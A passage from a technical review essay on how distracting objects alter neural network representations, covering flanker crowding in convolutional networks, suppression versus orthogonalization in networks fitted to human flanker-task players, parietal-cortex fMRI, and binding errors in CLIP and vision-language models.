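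The score also doesn't compare the clean distances directly with the distracted ones. Suppose there are three photographs, and the captions rank the three distances between them 1, 2, 3. The clean layer ranks the same distances 2, 1, 3, and the distracted layer ranks them 1, 3, 2. Both layers have a correlation of 0.5 with the captions, so the change in agreement is zero, even though the distractors have changed the geometry so much that the correlation between the clean and distracted distances is −0.5. An exact match like this is unlikely with 1,150 photographs, but a small score still doesn't guarantee that the geometry changed little.

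Agreement can also change when the distractor doesn't interfere with the target, because different photographs contained different distractors, and the distances between distracted activation vectors include differences between those distractors. This would happen in a network that represented the target and the distractor in entirely separate dimensions, even though a decoder that read only the target's dimensions would be unaffected. A pasted picture that resembles the photograph in meaning tends to preserve the caption-based distances, while one with a different meaning disrupts them. The larger scores for semantic distractors therefore don't prove that those distractors interfere more with the target itself.

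Finally, the same proportional loss of agreement produces a higher score in a layer that started with more agreement. If a distractor removes a fifth of the agreement, a layer with a correlation of 0.30 gets a score of 0.06, and one with a correlation of 0.10 gets 0.02. CLIP-trained networks agreed better with the captions before any distractor appeared, which could explain part of their apparent sensitivity.

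The accuracy figures provide a partial check. Opiełka and colleagues measured how often one of a network's top five predictions matched an object in the original photograph.

| Network | Accuracy without a distractor | Semantic distractor | Salient and semantic distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.9% | −2.6 points | −1.1 points |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 41.8% | −1.5 points | −3.4 points |
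| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 42.5% | −1.9 points | −1.7 points |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 43.7% | −5.7 points | −5.7 points |

The transformers started from similar accuracies, but the CLIP-trained one lost about three times as much accuracy, so its greater sensitivity to meaning is probably real. The ResNet results are less consistent. In the ImageNet-trained ResNets, distractors that were both salient and semantic disturbed the caption-based geometry most, but ResNet-50 lost less accuracy with them than with distractors that were only semantic. One percentage point is about 12 photographs, so some of these differences may be noise. Control and salient distractors changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Opiełka and colleagues suspect that this understates the effect of salient distractors. In one of their examples, the network attended to a conspicuous pasted elephant but still gave a correct label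 because the original photograph also contained elephants.

A distractor can be as large as the whole background. Jacob and colleagues showed VGG-16 objects in suitable and unsuitable scenes, such as a hatchet in a forest and a hatchet in a supermarket. The accuracy of its first guess was 27 percent lower in the unsuitable scenes, compared with drops of 13 and 14 percent in two studies of people. In the later layers of all the networks they tested, activations for unsuitable scenes were also farther from the object's average activation vector than those for suitable scenes. The early layers showed no such effect, which fits the idea that the network must combine information over a wide area before the background's meaning can have an effect.

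### Flankers in convolutional networks and in people

The simplest case of a second object is a letter or digit with others beside it. In human peripheral vision, nearby objects can make an object unrecognisable without covering any of it, which is called crowding. Nearby objects affect convolutional networks differently.

*Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* describes networks trained on eight isolated letters and two kinds of scene, then tested on the same letters with flankers. A small network similar to AlexNet identified 97 percent of isolated letters but at most 35 percent of letters with a single flanker. VGG-16 was somewhat more robust to flankers but identified only 73 percent of isolated letters. DenseNet-121, a much deeper network whose layers also receive direct input from many earlier layers, lost far less accuracy with a single flanker. With two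 flankers its accuracy fell further, usually to between 60 and 85 percent.

| | People | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of distance | Flankers do no harm beyond about half the target's distance from the point of gaze | Weak; for the small network, extrapolation puts the limit at nearly the full width of the picture |
| Flanker of opposite contrast, such as black beside white | Crowds much less | No consistent difference |
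| Size of the letters | No effect | Varies between networks |
| More harmful side | The flanker farther from the centre of view | The flanker nearer the centre |
| Mistakes | Often the flanker's identity | The flanker's identity hardly more often than any other letter |

In both people and networks, flankers on the line through the target and the centre of the picture impaired recognition more than flankers at right angles to that line. But the flanker letters S and H, which the networks had not been trained on, sometimes caused erratic results in the networks, such as lower accuracy when the flankers were farther from the target.

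When the networks misidentified the target, they rarely reported the flanker's letter, so they probably weren't simply recognising the wrong object. The paper suggests that they pool features of the target and the flanker into a mixture that matches neither. Volokitin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the pooling in small networks. Flankers impaired recognition more in networks that pooled early, presumably because the target's features merged with the flankers' before later layers could use them.

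Both studies measured accuracy rather than activations, so their results don't show whether the information about the target was lost or only moved. Networks trained only on isolated targets would fail in either case, as would a decoder trained on clean activations.

To see whether training could solve the problem, Volokitin and colleagues trained more networks on digits that always had a flanker on each side, at a fixed distance. These networks recognised flanked digits even better than isolated ones, so flankers at that distance did not make digits impossible to recognise. But when the distance doubled, accuracy fell below the level for isolated digits. Making a network robust this way would require training it on every possible arrangement of target and flankers, which they consider infeasible.

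## Does a trained network remove the distractor or keep it apart from the target?

Volokitin and colleagues showed with digits that training can make a network resistant to flankers, but we can't tell how from accuracy alone. The network might no longer represent the flankers, or it might still represent them in a way that doesn't affect the answer. Jaffe and colleagues compared these two explanations in networks that imitate people playing a flanker game.

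### Two ways to protect the answer

A network suppresses the distractor if information about it is lost through the layers, and orthogonalizes it if the information stays but lies in directions that the target's decoder does not use.

Suppose that a target bird faces left or right, and so do its flankers. A layer has two units, and we measure their activations relative to their average over all pictures, so they can be negative. A right-facing target contributes (2, 0) and a left-facing one (−2, 0). A decoder labels the target "right" if the first activation is positive. The table shows a right-facing target with left-facing flankers. (Right-facing flankers would contribute the opposite vector.)

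| | Flankers' contribution | Activation vector | Decoder's result | Is the flankers' direction still in the layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same axis as the target | (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1, wrong | yes |
| Suppressed | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2, correct | no |
| Orthogonal | (0, −3) | (2, −3) | 2, correct | yes |
| 60° from the target's axis | (−1.5, −2.6) | (0.5, −2.6) | 0.5, barely correct | yes |

If the decoder's weights have length 1, the flankers change its result by

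interference = ‖f‖ cos θ

where f is their contribution and θ is the angle between f and the decoder's weights. Suppression reduces the length of f, and orthogonalization reduces the cosine. Either is enough by itself, and a network can combine them.

If a network's output doesn't depend on the flankers, the network must discard information about them at some point. Suppression removes it in the layers before the output, whereas orthogonalization can preserve it until the final readout.

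### One network for each player

The game, Lost in Migration, is part of the Lumosity brain-training platform. The player reports which way the central bird faces. This bird and its flankers can each face left, right, up or down. Like the flankers' direction, the birds' layout and position are irrelevant to the answer. The birds can form seven layouts, such as a line, a V or a cross, and can appear almost anywhere in the game window.

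Jaffe and colleagues selected 75 players aged 23 to 87, took 25,000 trials from each, and fitted a separate network to each player. Each network has six convolutional layers and a fully connected layer. It outputs the average speeds of four competitors in a race, one for each possible answer. On each trial, the model draws each competitor's speed from a normal distribution with that average and a standard deviation of 1. The first to reach a threshold determines the choice. The response time is the duration of the race plus a constant for seeing the picture and pressing the key.

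In earlier work of this kind, researchers trained a network to do the task and only then related its outputs to human behaviour. Jaffe and colleagues adjusted the network's weights and the parameters of the race together to make the model reproduce the player's choices and response times, including the mistakes. Ten of their 85 training runs failed, and they left those networks out.

The remaining networks captured how strongly flankers affected each player. The correlation between networks and players was 0.92 on new pictures for the accuracy effect (accuracy on congruent trials minus accuracy on incongruent ones) and 0.77 for the response-time effect (the extra time people take on incongruent trials). The two effects have different causes in the model. Incongruent flankers lower the average speed of the correct answer, which slows responses. They also make the answer for their own direction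 faster than the other wrong answers, which produces errors.

### From specialised units to a shared code

To see how this interference arises, Jaffe and colleagues trained linear decoders on each layer's response to new incongruent pictures. For each set of convolutional units that share weights, they kept only the highest activation anywhere in the picture. Each set therefore counts as one "unit", and there are 64 in the first layer and 256 in the sixth.

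| Layer | Accuracy of target decoding | Average information in single units | Target–flanker alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | low | not meaningful |
| 2 | below 50% | rising | not meaningful |
| 3 | above 90% | rising | high |
| 4 | at least 97% | high | falling |
| 5 and 6 | still high | falling | falling |
| 7 (fully connected) | still high | rises sharply | falling |

The 27 percent in the first layer is based only on each detector's highest activation. That leaves out where in the picture the detector responded, information that could help distinguish the central bird from its neighbours. A decoder with access to every position might do better.

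A unit's information is the mutual information between its activation and the target's direction, scaled from 0, where the activation provides no information about the direction, to 1, where it fully determines the direction. From the second layer to the fourth, a growing share of units responded more strongly to one direction than to the other three. These units became less common in the fifth and sixth layers, where more units responded less to one direction than to the others or had a more complicated pattern of responses across directions.

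The participation ratio also rose sharply in the fifth and sixth layers, which Jaffe and colleagues describe as an increase in the dimensionality of the target representation. However, they first subtracted the average activation vector for each target direction, so the ratio measures how many dimensions pictures with the same target direction differ along. Its rise could reflect how the network represents flankers, layouts and positions more than how it represents the target.

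Flanker information changed in a similar way. A decoder could read the flankers' direction with more than 90 percent accuracy by the third layer. Accuracy then declined somewhat but remained relatively high, while the information in single units fell much further. Someone who examined only single units would greatly overestimate how much the network suppressed the flankers.

### Does the target's code transfer to new flankers?

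If the network represents the target the same way regardless of which way the flankers face, a decoder trained with one flanker direction should work with the others. Jaffe and colleagues trained a decoder on pictures whose flankers all faced one direction, such as down, and tested it on pictures whose flankers faced the other directions. Accuracy rose from about chance in the first layer to roughly 60 percent in the deepest layers, which was lower than for transfer to new layouts or positions. They attribute the shortfall to the flankers' influence on the network, because nearly all the network's errors on incongruent trials matched the flankers' direction.

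The design of the test may better explain the 60 percent accuracy. All these analyses used only incongruent trials, so the training pictures with downward flankers include no downward targets, and the decoder can't learn to answer "down". If the directions are balanced, a third of the test pictures have a downward target, so even a perfectly transferable code would give only 67 percent accuracy, and 60 percent is about nine tenths of that. The tests with new layouts and positions had no such limit, because their training pictures contained all four target directions.

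### Which measure predicts interference?

The networks differed in how strongly flankers affected their accuracy and speed, as the players did. If suppression explained these differences, flanker effects should have been larger in networks that retained more flanker information. If orthogonalization did, they should have been larger in networks whose target and flanker subspaces were more nearly parallel.

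Jaffe and colleagues used the weights of their decoders to define the subspaces. The target decoder consists of four smaller decoders, each of which separates one direction from the rest. Their four weight vectors span the target subspace, and the four from the flanker decoder span the flanker subspace. The alignment score measures how nearly parallel the two subspaces are.

| Measure, computed in each layer | Larger accuracy effect? | Larger response-time effect? |
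|---|---|---|
| More accurate flanker decoding | no | no |
| More flanker information in single units | only in layer 3 | no |
| Higher target–flanker alignment | yes, in later layers | no |

"Yes" here means that the correlation across the 75 networks was positive and statistically significant after correcting for testing seven layers. For alignment, the paper identifies the fourth layer as the first with such a correlation, but the same sentence also lists the third.

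Alignment was high in the third layer, which suggests that the network first learns a general code for direction that it uses for both targets and flankers. Alignment fell in later layers, where the network apparently separates the two. This would help explain why networks with only three to five layers usually failed to reach human accuracy in preliminary experiments. Those networks also had fewer parameters, as Jaffe and colleagues point out, so depth may not have been the reason.

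Alignment should fall somewhat just because the layers get wider. The expected alignment of two random four-dimensional subspaces is at most √(k/n), which is 0.18 for n = 128 active units and 0.06 for n = 1,024. The added width would therefore account for a drop of only about 0.1, and it hardly affects comparisons between networks at the same layer.

Jaffe and colleagues conclude that the location of the flanker information matters, not its amount. In their account, any flanker signal in the target subspace reaches the output and speeds up the flankers' answer. This would produce errors, and it fits the finding that alignment predicted accuracy but not response time.

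The evidence against suppression is weaker than the evidence that alignment plays a role, because decoding accuracy is a poor measure of how strongly a network represents something. Suppose the flankers in the orthogonal case above contribute (0, −0.3) or (0, 0.3) instead of (0, −3) or (0, 3). The network has removed nine tenths of the flanker signal, but a decoder that reads the second unit still recovers the flankers' direction every time. In the real networks, layout and position also change the activations, so a weak flanker signal would be harder to decode, but accuracy could still stay near its maximum even after a lot of suppression. If accuracy is high in all the networks, it also varies too little to predict much. The information in single units is no better a measure, because it can fall when the signal spreads over more units without getting weaker.

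### Networks that never imitated people

Jaffe and colleagues also trained 75 networks to report the target's true direction, using the same architecture and pictures. In these task-trained networks, flankers had no effect on accuracy, and alignment was lower from the third layer onwards than in the networks fitted to people, as orthogonalization predicts.

In the fifth and sixth layers of the task-trained networks, a decoder still recovered the flankers' direction about as accurately as in the networks fitted to people, and single units carried more information about it. So training on a task in which flankers are only a nuisance did not remove this information from these layers. Training adjusts weights to reduce errors, and removing flanker information from activation directions that the output ignores would not reduce them.

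The task-trained networks do seem to suppress the birds' layout. In their fifth and sixth layers, layout was notably harder to decode than in the networks fitted to people, and single units carried less information about it. This is possibly because layout affected most players' response times, so a network that imitates a player has to retain some information about it, while a task-trained network doesn't have to. But the same reasoning would apply to the flankers, so it doesn't explain why layout information declined and flanker information did not.

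Identical interference inside the two kinds of network could produce flanker errors in only one of them, which complicates the behavioural comparison. In the race model, random variation in speed can let a competitor with a slightly lower average speed win, but a task-trained network's answer is always the direction with the highest output. Suppose a picture gives the target's direction an output of 3, the flankers' direction 1 and the others 0. A task-trained network would be right every time. If these outputs were average speeds in the race, and all the competitors started level, the flankers' direction would beat the target's on about 8 percent of trials, compared with 2 percent for each of the other directions.

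Some evidence suggests that flankers still interfered in the task-trained networks. The networks gave their chosen answer a higher probability on congruent trials than on incongruent ones, and the difference was large relative to its variation across networks (about one standard deviation). The networks therefore may not have fully separated the target from the flankers, even though their accuracy was the same on both types of trial.

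### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation across networks doesn't show that alignment causes errors; only intervention experiments can settle that. Alignment and errors could both result from something else, such as how strongly the player's mistakes forced the network to respond to flankers.

The correlation in the last hidden layer may also be almost inevitable. The outputs are weighted sums of that layer's activations, so flankers can speed up the answer they indicate only by moving the activations along the output weights. If the target decoder's weights resemble the output weights, a network that makes more flanker errors will tend to have a higher alignment in that layer. The correlations in the fourth to sixth layers are more informative because nonlinear operations still lie between those layers and the answer.

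The subspaces also come from trained decoders, and the angle between two decoders doesn't measure interference. Suppose that the target's direction adds (1, 0) or (−1, 0) to the activations of two units, and the flankers' direction adds (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Subtracting the second activation from the first recovers the target's direction exactly, and the second activation alone gives the flankers' direction. These decoders have weights (1, −1) and (0, 1), so their alignment is 0.71, even though the flankers don't affect the target decoder's output.

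Using only incongruent trials could distort the angles too. On these trials, the target never faces the same way as the flankers, so right-facing flankers are evidence that the target does not face right. A decoder for the target might give some weight to flanker signals, which would raise the alignment even if the network kept target and flankers in separate directions. A more direct test would be to change only the flankers in each picture and measure how far the activations move along the network's own readout directions. That distance would reflect both the length of the shift and its cosine with the readout directions.

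The evidence is also narrow. All the networks had the same architecture, started from the same random seed and processed drawings of birds on one blue background. The variation between them came from the players' data, so the study doesn't show how much alignment would vary with a different architecture or different initial weights.

### The reviewers' objection about time

The public reviews of the paper by Jaffe and colleagues raise a different objection, about how well the model describes people. On incongruent trials, people are less accurate when they respond quickly, but the fitted networks show the opposite trend. Psychologists often explain the human pattern by assuming that the flankers' influence starts strong and then fades. The network can't reproduce this fading because it outputs one fixed set of average speeds for each picture.

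One reviewer argued that a model with fading influence might not need orthogonalization. The interference could arise when the decision process reads out the visual information, even if the visual representation never changed. On this view, the networks may have developed their geometry only because the model had no other way to reproduce the players' errors.

Jaffe and colleagues replied that they were explaining why the average accuracy effect is larger for some players than for others, which doesn't require an account of timing. They added that both mechanisms could operate together. This seems a reasonable defence of the finding as a description of the networks, which have this geometry whether or not the human brain does. The objection matters much more for the claim that people resist flankers in the same way, since a model that gets the timing of errors wrong may have the wrong mechanism.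 The journal's editors rated the evidence "solid" but noted a remaining gap between the model and the behavioural data.

### A test in human parietal cortex

Brain recordings provide a check independent of the race model. Xu (2024), in *The human posterior parietal cortices orthogonalize the representation of different streams*, scanned 14 people while they remembered a picture of a bike, a couch, a hanger or a shoe. During the delay, the screen was either blank or showed a stream of pictures of a different one of these objects. The participants then judged whether a new picture matched the one they remembered.

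Xu trained a linear decoder to distinguish, for example, remembered bikes from remembered hangers on trials where couches were the distractors. She then tested it on trials with couches and on trials with shoes instead. If the target's code doesn't depend on the distractor, the decoder should do equally well in both cases.

She also computed the angle between two lines. One line joins the activity patterns for the two targets when couches are the distractors, and the other joins them when shoes are. If the distractor doesn't alter how the targets' patterns differ, the lines are parallel and the angle is 0.

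| Brain region | Does accuracy drop with a new distractor? | Angle, averaged over individuals | Angle from group data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas (V1 to V4) | yes | above 40° | 73° |
| Object-processing areas | yes | above 40° | 63° |
| Upper parietal areas (IPS2 to IPS4) | no | below 20° | 0° |

The individual angles are somewhat too large, because noise can only push an angle up from zero. For the group figures, Xu averaged the data of all participants but one, leaving out each participant in turn. These averages share nearly all their data, so they agree closely even if the underlying angle is uncertain. The contrast between regions doesn't depend on the group averages, since it also appears in the individual angles and in the decoding. A weaker signal in parietal cortex is unlikely to explain the contrast, because target decoding was similarly strong in all three regions.

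Xu calls the parietal geometry orthogonal, but her measures differ from the alignment score. In parietal cortex, the lines joining the two targets were parallel, and so were the lines joining the two distractors. The four points therefore form a parallelogram, and changing the distractor shifts both targets by the same vector. A parallelogram doesn't need right angles, and a common shift can still move targets across a decoder's boundary. In the bird example, flankers on the same axis as the target also leave the target lines parallel, but a decoder trained with left-facing flankers would be right only half the time with right-facing ones. So the angles alone would not show that the target is protected, and the decoder's successful transfer is stronger evidence.

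In a second experiment, 12 people remembered two objects shown one after the other in the same place. During the delay, a decoder for one object was just as accurate when the other object changed, in both visual and parietal areas. While people were still viewing the objects, that change lowered the decoder's accuracy in the visual areas. The separation in those areas may therefore develop only after the pictures disappear, and a network that processes each picture in a single pass could not reproduce that.

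The study can't link geometry to mistakes, because participants answered 94 percent of trials correctly both with and without distractors. It also doesn't rule out suppression. Xu suggests that parietal cortex may filter distractors to some extent, although the distractors were still easier to decode there than the remembered targets.

*Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction* reports that in early visual cortex, a decoder trained on remembered orientations did less well on distractor orientations, and vice versa. This indicates that targets and distractors have at least partly separate codes in a region where Xu found that distractors altered the target's code. Both results can be right, since the two codes can differ even if the target's code changes with the distractor. In higher visual regions, distractors were hard to decode, which either suppression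 or a signal too weak for the scanner to detect could explain.

Xu also notes that convolutional networks trained to classify objects do not separate an object's identity from its position or size in the way the human visual system does. The target decoders in the flanker networks did transfer to new positions, but they had to distinguish only four directions of the same bird.

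## What happens when several objects share one representation in a vision-language model?

The flanker networks could learn to protect the target because it was always the central bird. A vision-language model has no fixed target, because the question may be about any object in the picture. In the models discussed here, the image encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so it can't suppress the distractors in advance. It has to represent every object and which features belong to it.

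### A red square and a blue circle

Suppose a network has one vector for each feature and represents a scene by adding up the vectors of all the features in it. A red square and a blue circle then give

red + square + blue + circle

If a model represents a scene by adding one vector for each color and shape, a red square and a blue circle give the same sum as a blue square and a red circle. Nothing computed from that sum can tell the two scenes apart. The binding problem is the task of keeping track of which features belong together. Reporting a red circle in the first scene would be a binding error.

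One solution is a combination-specific code, in which "red square" has its own vector, unrelated to those for "red circle" and "blue square". The two scenes then have different sums. But six colours and six shapes need 36 vectors instead of the 12 in a feature-sharing code, and nothing the network learns about red squares carries over to red circles.

The codes also differ in how distractors affect a search. Suppose the target is a green letter L. Suppose also that all feature vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and that each combination vector is as long as the sum of two feature vectors. A simple detector takes the inner product of the scene's vector and the target's vector.

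| Object in the scene | Adds to the detector's result, feature-sharing code | Adds to the result, combination-specific code |
|---|---|---|
| Green L (the target) | 2 | 2 |
| Red L | 1 | 0 |
| Green T | 1 | 0 |
| Red T | 0 | 0 |

A red L and a green T together produce the same result as the target in the feature-sharing code, but they contribute nothing in the combination-specific code because their vectors there don't overlap with the target's.

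### The 2024 hypothesis

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) proposed that the binding problem explains why models that describe complicated photographs well can fail to count or find simple shapes. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all leading models at the time.

In one search task, the models looked for a green circle among 4 to 50 red ones, and they were always right. In another, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop, since it varied over the same range in both tasks. In the first task, any green reveals the target, so the model doesn't need to represent which features belong together.

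The models made more errors describing whole scenes that contained more "feature triplets". For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could lead a model to report a yellow X. Presenting pairs of objects as separate images helped, for example raising GPT-4v's accuracy at listing all the features in a puzzle from 85 to 100 percent.

Campbell and colleagues concluded that the models must use feature-sharing codes, because a combination-specific code would not produce such errors. They inferred this entirely from behaviour, because they had no access to the proprietary models' activations. Two studies from 2026 looked for the predicted geometry in smaller models with public weights.

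### Does overlap between concept vectors predict errors?

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, examined Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of 36 colour-shape combinations, they made 81 pictures of a single object in different positions. To get a "concept vector" for each combination, they averaged the activation vectors of the relevant visual tokens as they entered the language model, subtracted the overall mean and scaled the result to length 1. The cosine between two concept vectors was clearly higher when the objects shared a colour or a shape than when they shared neither, as a feature-sharing code predicts.

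They then showed the models pictures with up to 40 distractors and asked whether a particular combination was present. For each picture, they took the highest cosine similarity between the target's concept vector and any distractor's. They sorted the pictures into bins by this value and correlated it with accuracy across the bins.

| Correlation | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine and search accuracy, target present | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
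| Highest cosine and search accuracy, target absent | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.69 |
| Cosines and confidence in colour comparison | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Hue differences and confidence in colour comparison | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The search correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Averaging within bins removes most of the variation between pictures, which pushes correlations up. The highest cosine also depends mainly on whether any distractor shares a feature with the target, which we could see in the picture without measuring activations. A stricter test would be whether the cosine predicts errors among pictures that are alike in this respect.

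Similar distractors made the models miss targets that were present and report targets that were absent. The simple detector above explains only the false reports, because distractors that share features with the target raise the detector's result, which should make it more likely to report a target.

The colour comparison has a better control. Savietto and colleagues computed concept vectors for 100 hues, then showed the models 4 to 12 coloured squares and asked which was closest to a query colour in a second picture. They measured confidence as the logit of the chosen answer minus the average logit of the others. They predicted it from the chosen colour's similarity to the query colour minus the average similarity of the other colours. This predictor explained 60 to 71 percent of the variance in confidence when similarity was the cosine between concept vectors, compared with 36 to 44 percent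 when it was based on differences in hue.

However, cosines predicted which colour the models chose only slightly better than hue differences did (70 to 75 percent correct, against 67 to 72 percent). So although the paper describes both tasks as showing patterns of error, cosines in this task are more strongly related to confidence than to errors.

### Distractors with shared features attract attention

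In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested more directly which code Qwen2.5-VL uses. They showed the model single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape, averaged each combination's activation vectors over 81 positions, and correlated these averages pairwise. Unlike in a dissimilarity matrix, high values in the resulting table mean that letters are similar. They compared this table with two ideal ones. In the feature-sharing table, letters with one feature in common have intermediate similarity, while in the combination-specific table, each letter is similar only to itself.

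Qwen's table correlated 0.93 with the feature-sharing ideal and 0.63 with the combination-specific one. The two ideals resemble each other because each letter is identical to itself in both. If the intermediate similarity is 0.5, even a perfect feature-sharing code would score 0.63 on the combination-specific ideal, so Qwen's score does not necessarily mean that it partly uses a combination-specific code. Both correlations were lower in LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 and 0.56) and much lower in Gemma 3 (0.62 and 0.46).

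A model can have binding information even if its similarity table fits the feature-sharing ideal almost perfectly. Suppose each object's vector is the sum of its two feature vectors plus a vector half as long that is unique to the combination. The extra vectors would distinguish a red square and blue circle from a blue square and red circle, but the table would still correlate above 0.99 with the ideal.

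In their second test, Haputhanthri and colleagues examined attention using pictures of 50 letters: the target, about 33 distractors that shared its colour or shape, and about 16 that shared neither. Qwen attended more to the distractors that shared a feature with the target than to the others.

Attention may also explain the missed targets. A vision-language model represents a picture with many tokens, so different objects mostly occupy different tokens until attention combines them. A token's attention weight grows exponentially with how well it matches a query vector. In a made-up example, the target's match score is 6. A distractor scores 3 if it shares a feature with the target in a feature-sharing code, and 0 otherwise.

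| | Share of attention, feature-sharing code | Share of attention, combination-specific code |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 37% | 89% |
| 33 distractors with a shared feature | 61% | 7% |
| 16 other distractors | 1% | 4% |

In the feature-sharing code, each distractor gets far less attention than the target, but together the distractors get most of the attention. The target then contributes little to the weighted average, so the model could miss the target.

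Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that this kind of interference causes binding errors. Their attention measurements alone don't establish that, because a model that searched successfully would also attend to objects that resemble the target, and the researchers averaged attention over pictures instead of relating it to individual errors.

Their fine-tuning experiment adds some support. They trained one version of Qwen to answer directly and another to "point" by writing down the coordinates, shape and colour of each object before answering. The pointing version attended less to distractors and more to the target than the original model. Both fine-tuned versions were nearly perfect with one target. Having several targets in the picture should have made the task easier, but only the pointing version stayed accurate. Versions that wrote dots in place of the coordinates did less well, so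 the benefit didn't come only from writing a longer answer.

### Decodable in each modality, but not matched across them

CLIP is a purer case of several objects sharing one representation, because it compresses a whole picture into one vector and a whole caption into another. It matches pictures with captions by the cosine between these vectors. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP could match pictures of two objects with the correct caption rather than one with the attributes swapped. On three synthetic datasets, it was right 50 to 58 percent of the time, and chance is 50 percent.

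Linear decoders could recover the colour (or other attribute) of a named object with 95 to 99 percent accuracy from the picture's vector alone, and at least 99 percent from the caption's vector alone. Each vector therefore contained information about which attribute belonged to which object, which a plain sum of features would lose, even though comparing the two vectors didn't reveal it.

For example, this can happen in three dimensions if the first represents which features are present, the second represents how they are paired in pictures, and the third represents how they are paired in captions.

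| | Vector | Cosine with the picture | Cosine after turning the captions' third dimension into the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a red square and a blue circle | (2, 1, 0) | | |
| Correct caption | (2, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Swapped caption | (2, 0, −1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A decoder for pictures can read the second number and a decoder for captions can read the third, but the cosine is the same for both captions. In the flanker networks, the directions that the output ignored contained information about the flankers, so ignoring them was harmless. Here, the ignored directions contain information that the task requires.

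Koishigarina and colleagues found that a linear correction also works in CLIP. They left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform the caption vectors, using swapped captions as negative examples. Accuracy rose to between 94 and 97 percent. The cosine between the picture decoders' weights and the caption decoders' weights rose from at most 0.20 to at least 0.65. The improvement was smaller on SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, where accuracy on swapped captions rose from 62 to 74 percent.

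They suggest that CLIP never aligned the pairings because its training didn't require it. The model learns to distinguish a picture's caption from other pictures' captions, and a list of the things mentioned is usually enough to do this.

Their weaker evidence for binding is that a linear decoder could detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with more than 80 percent accuracy, even with 35 objects. A decoder could also do this from a plain sum of the objects' feature vectors, provided the sum preserves how many times each feature occurs. If "red" and "sphere" count +1 and "green" and "cube" count −1, each distractor contributes 0 and the target contributes 2. The decoding of swapped attributes is better evidence, because a plain sum is the same for both versions of the scene.

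### How CLIP combines objects and features

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) examined how CLIP's vectors come to contain this information. They estimated a vector for each object in a given position by averaging CLIP's vectors for the two-object scenes that contained it there, then tested how well sums of these object vectors reproduced the scene vectors.

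| Share of variance explained by | Pictures | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of object vectors | 84% | 92% |
| Sum of feature vectors | 71% | 84% |
| Sum of object vectors, untrained encoder | 53% | 69% |

Replacing one distractor with another shifts CLIP's vectors by roughly the same amount in the same direction, whatever the target. With pictures of simple rendered shapes, subtracting one object's vector from an image's vector and adding another's almost always gave a vector that matched the intended new scene.

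The second row shows that CLIP uses a mixture of the two codes. Most of the variance depends only on which features are present. How those features combine into objects accounts for another 13 percentage points of the variance for pictures and 8 for captions, but decoders can still read the pairing from this small share. Viewpoint in the face-recognition network was a more extreme case of the same pattern.

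When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the object vectors from each picture's vector, the accuracy of object decoding fell from 96 to 1 percent. They conclude that these components are responsible for the decoding. But subtracting the average vector for each object almost inevitably removes most of what a linear decoder could use, and accuracy also fell in an untrained encoder, from 71 percent to zero. Since decoding was 71 percent accurate without any training, successful decoding does not prove that training taught the model to bind.

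To find out why matching fails, they trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of each scene's features, then tested them on combinations of features they had not seen. A decoder could usually identify the individual features from the predicted picture vectors, but it identified the objects at most 20 percent of the time. CLIP's way of combining features apparently differs from one combination to the next, so there is little to make its two encoders' vectors match on new ones. The single matrix's success is consistent with this, because Koishigarina and colleagues were not testing new combinations.

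Feature sharing doesn't make binding errors inevitable. Uselis and colleagues trained CLIP-style models from scratch on synthetic scenes, and the models recognised unseen combinations almost perfectly once the training data covered enough of the possibilities (about half with 400 possible objects, and about 30 percent with at least 2,500). The models that generalised best had vectors that fitted a multiplicative rule. For example, if red and square are 1, and blue and circle are −1, multiplying the values within each object and then adding the results gives 2 for a red square and a blue circle, but −2 for a blue square and a red circle. The rule distinguishes the two scenes even though it uses the same feature values in every combination.

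### Information that the model may not use

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much binding information survives in crowded pictures. Each of their pictures contained 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. If O is the list of combinations present, Z is the representation and H is entropy (uncertainty measured in bits), the share of binding information is

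share = 1 − H(O given Z) / H(O)

They tested DINOv2, an image encoder that produces one summary token for the whole picture and a separate token for each patch.

| Tokens | Decoder | Share of binding information |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token | linear | 14.3% |
| Summary token | quadratic, which also multiplies pairs of activations | 44.9% |
| Summary token | deep network | 48.5% |
| All patch tokens | attention, then quadratic | 92.2% |

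After they discounted what the features alone reveal about the objects, the linear decoder's share fell to 0.8 percent. Koishigarina and colleagues found that linear decoders did much better on CLIP's vectors for two objects, but the decoders' accuracy on pictures fell from about 90 to 60 percent as the number of objects increased.

Vision-language models generally pass the image encoder's patch tokens to the language model, so most of the binding information may well reach it. If so, the models' errors would come from failing to use that information rather than from losing it in the encoder. This extrapolates from DINOv2, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether any model uses the information.

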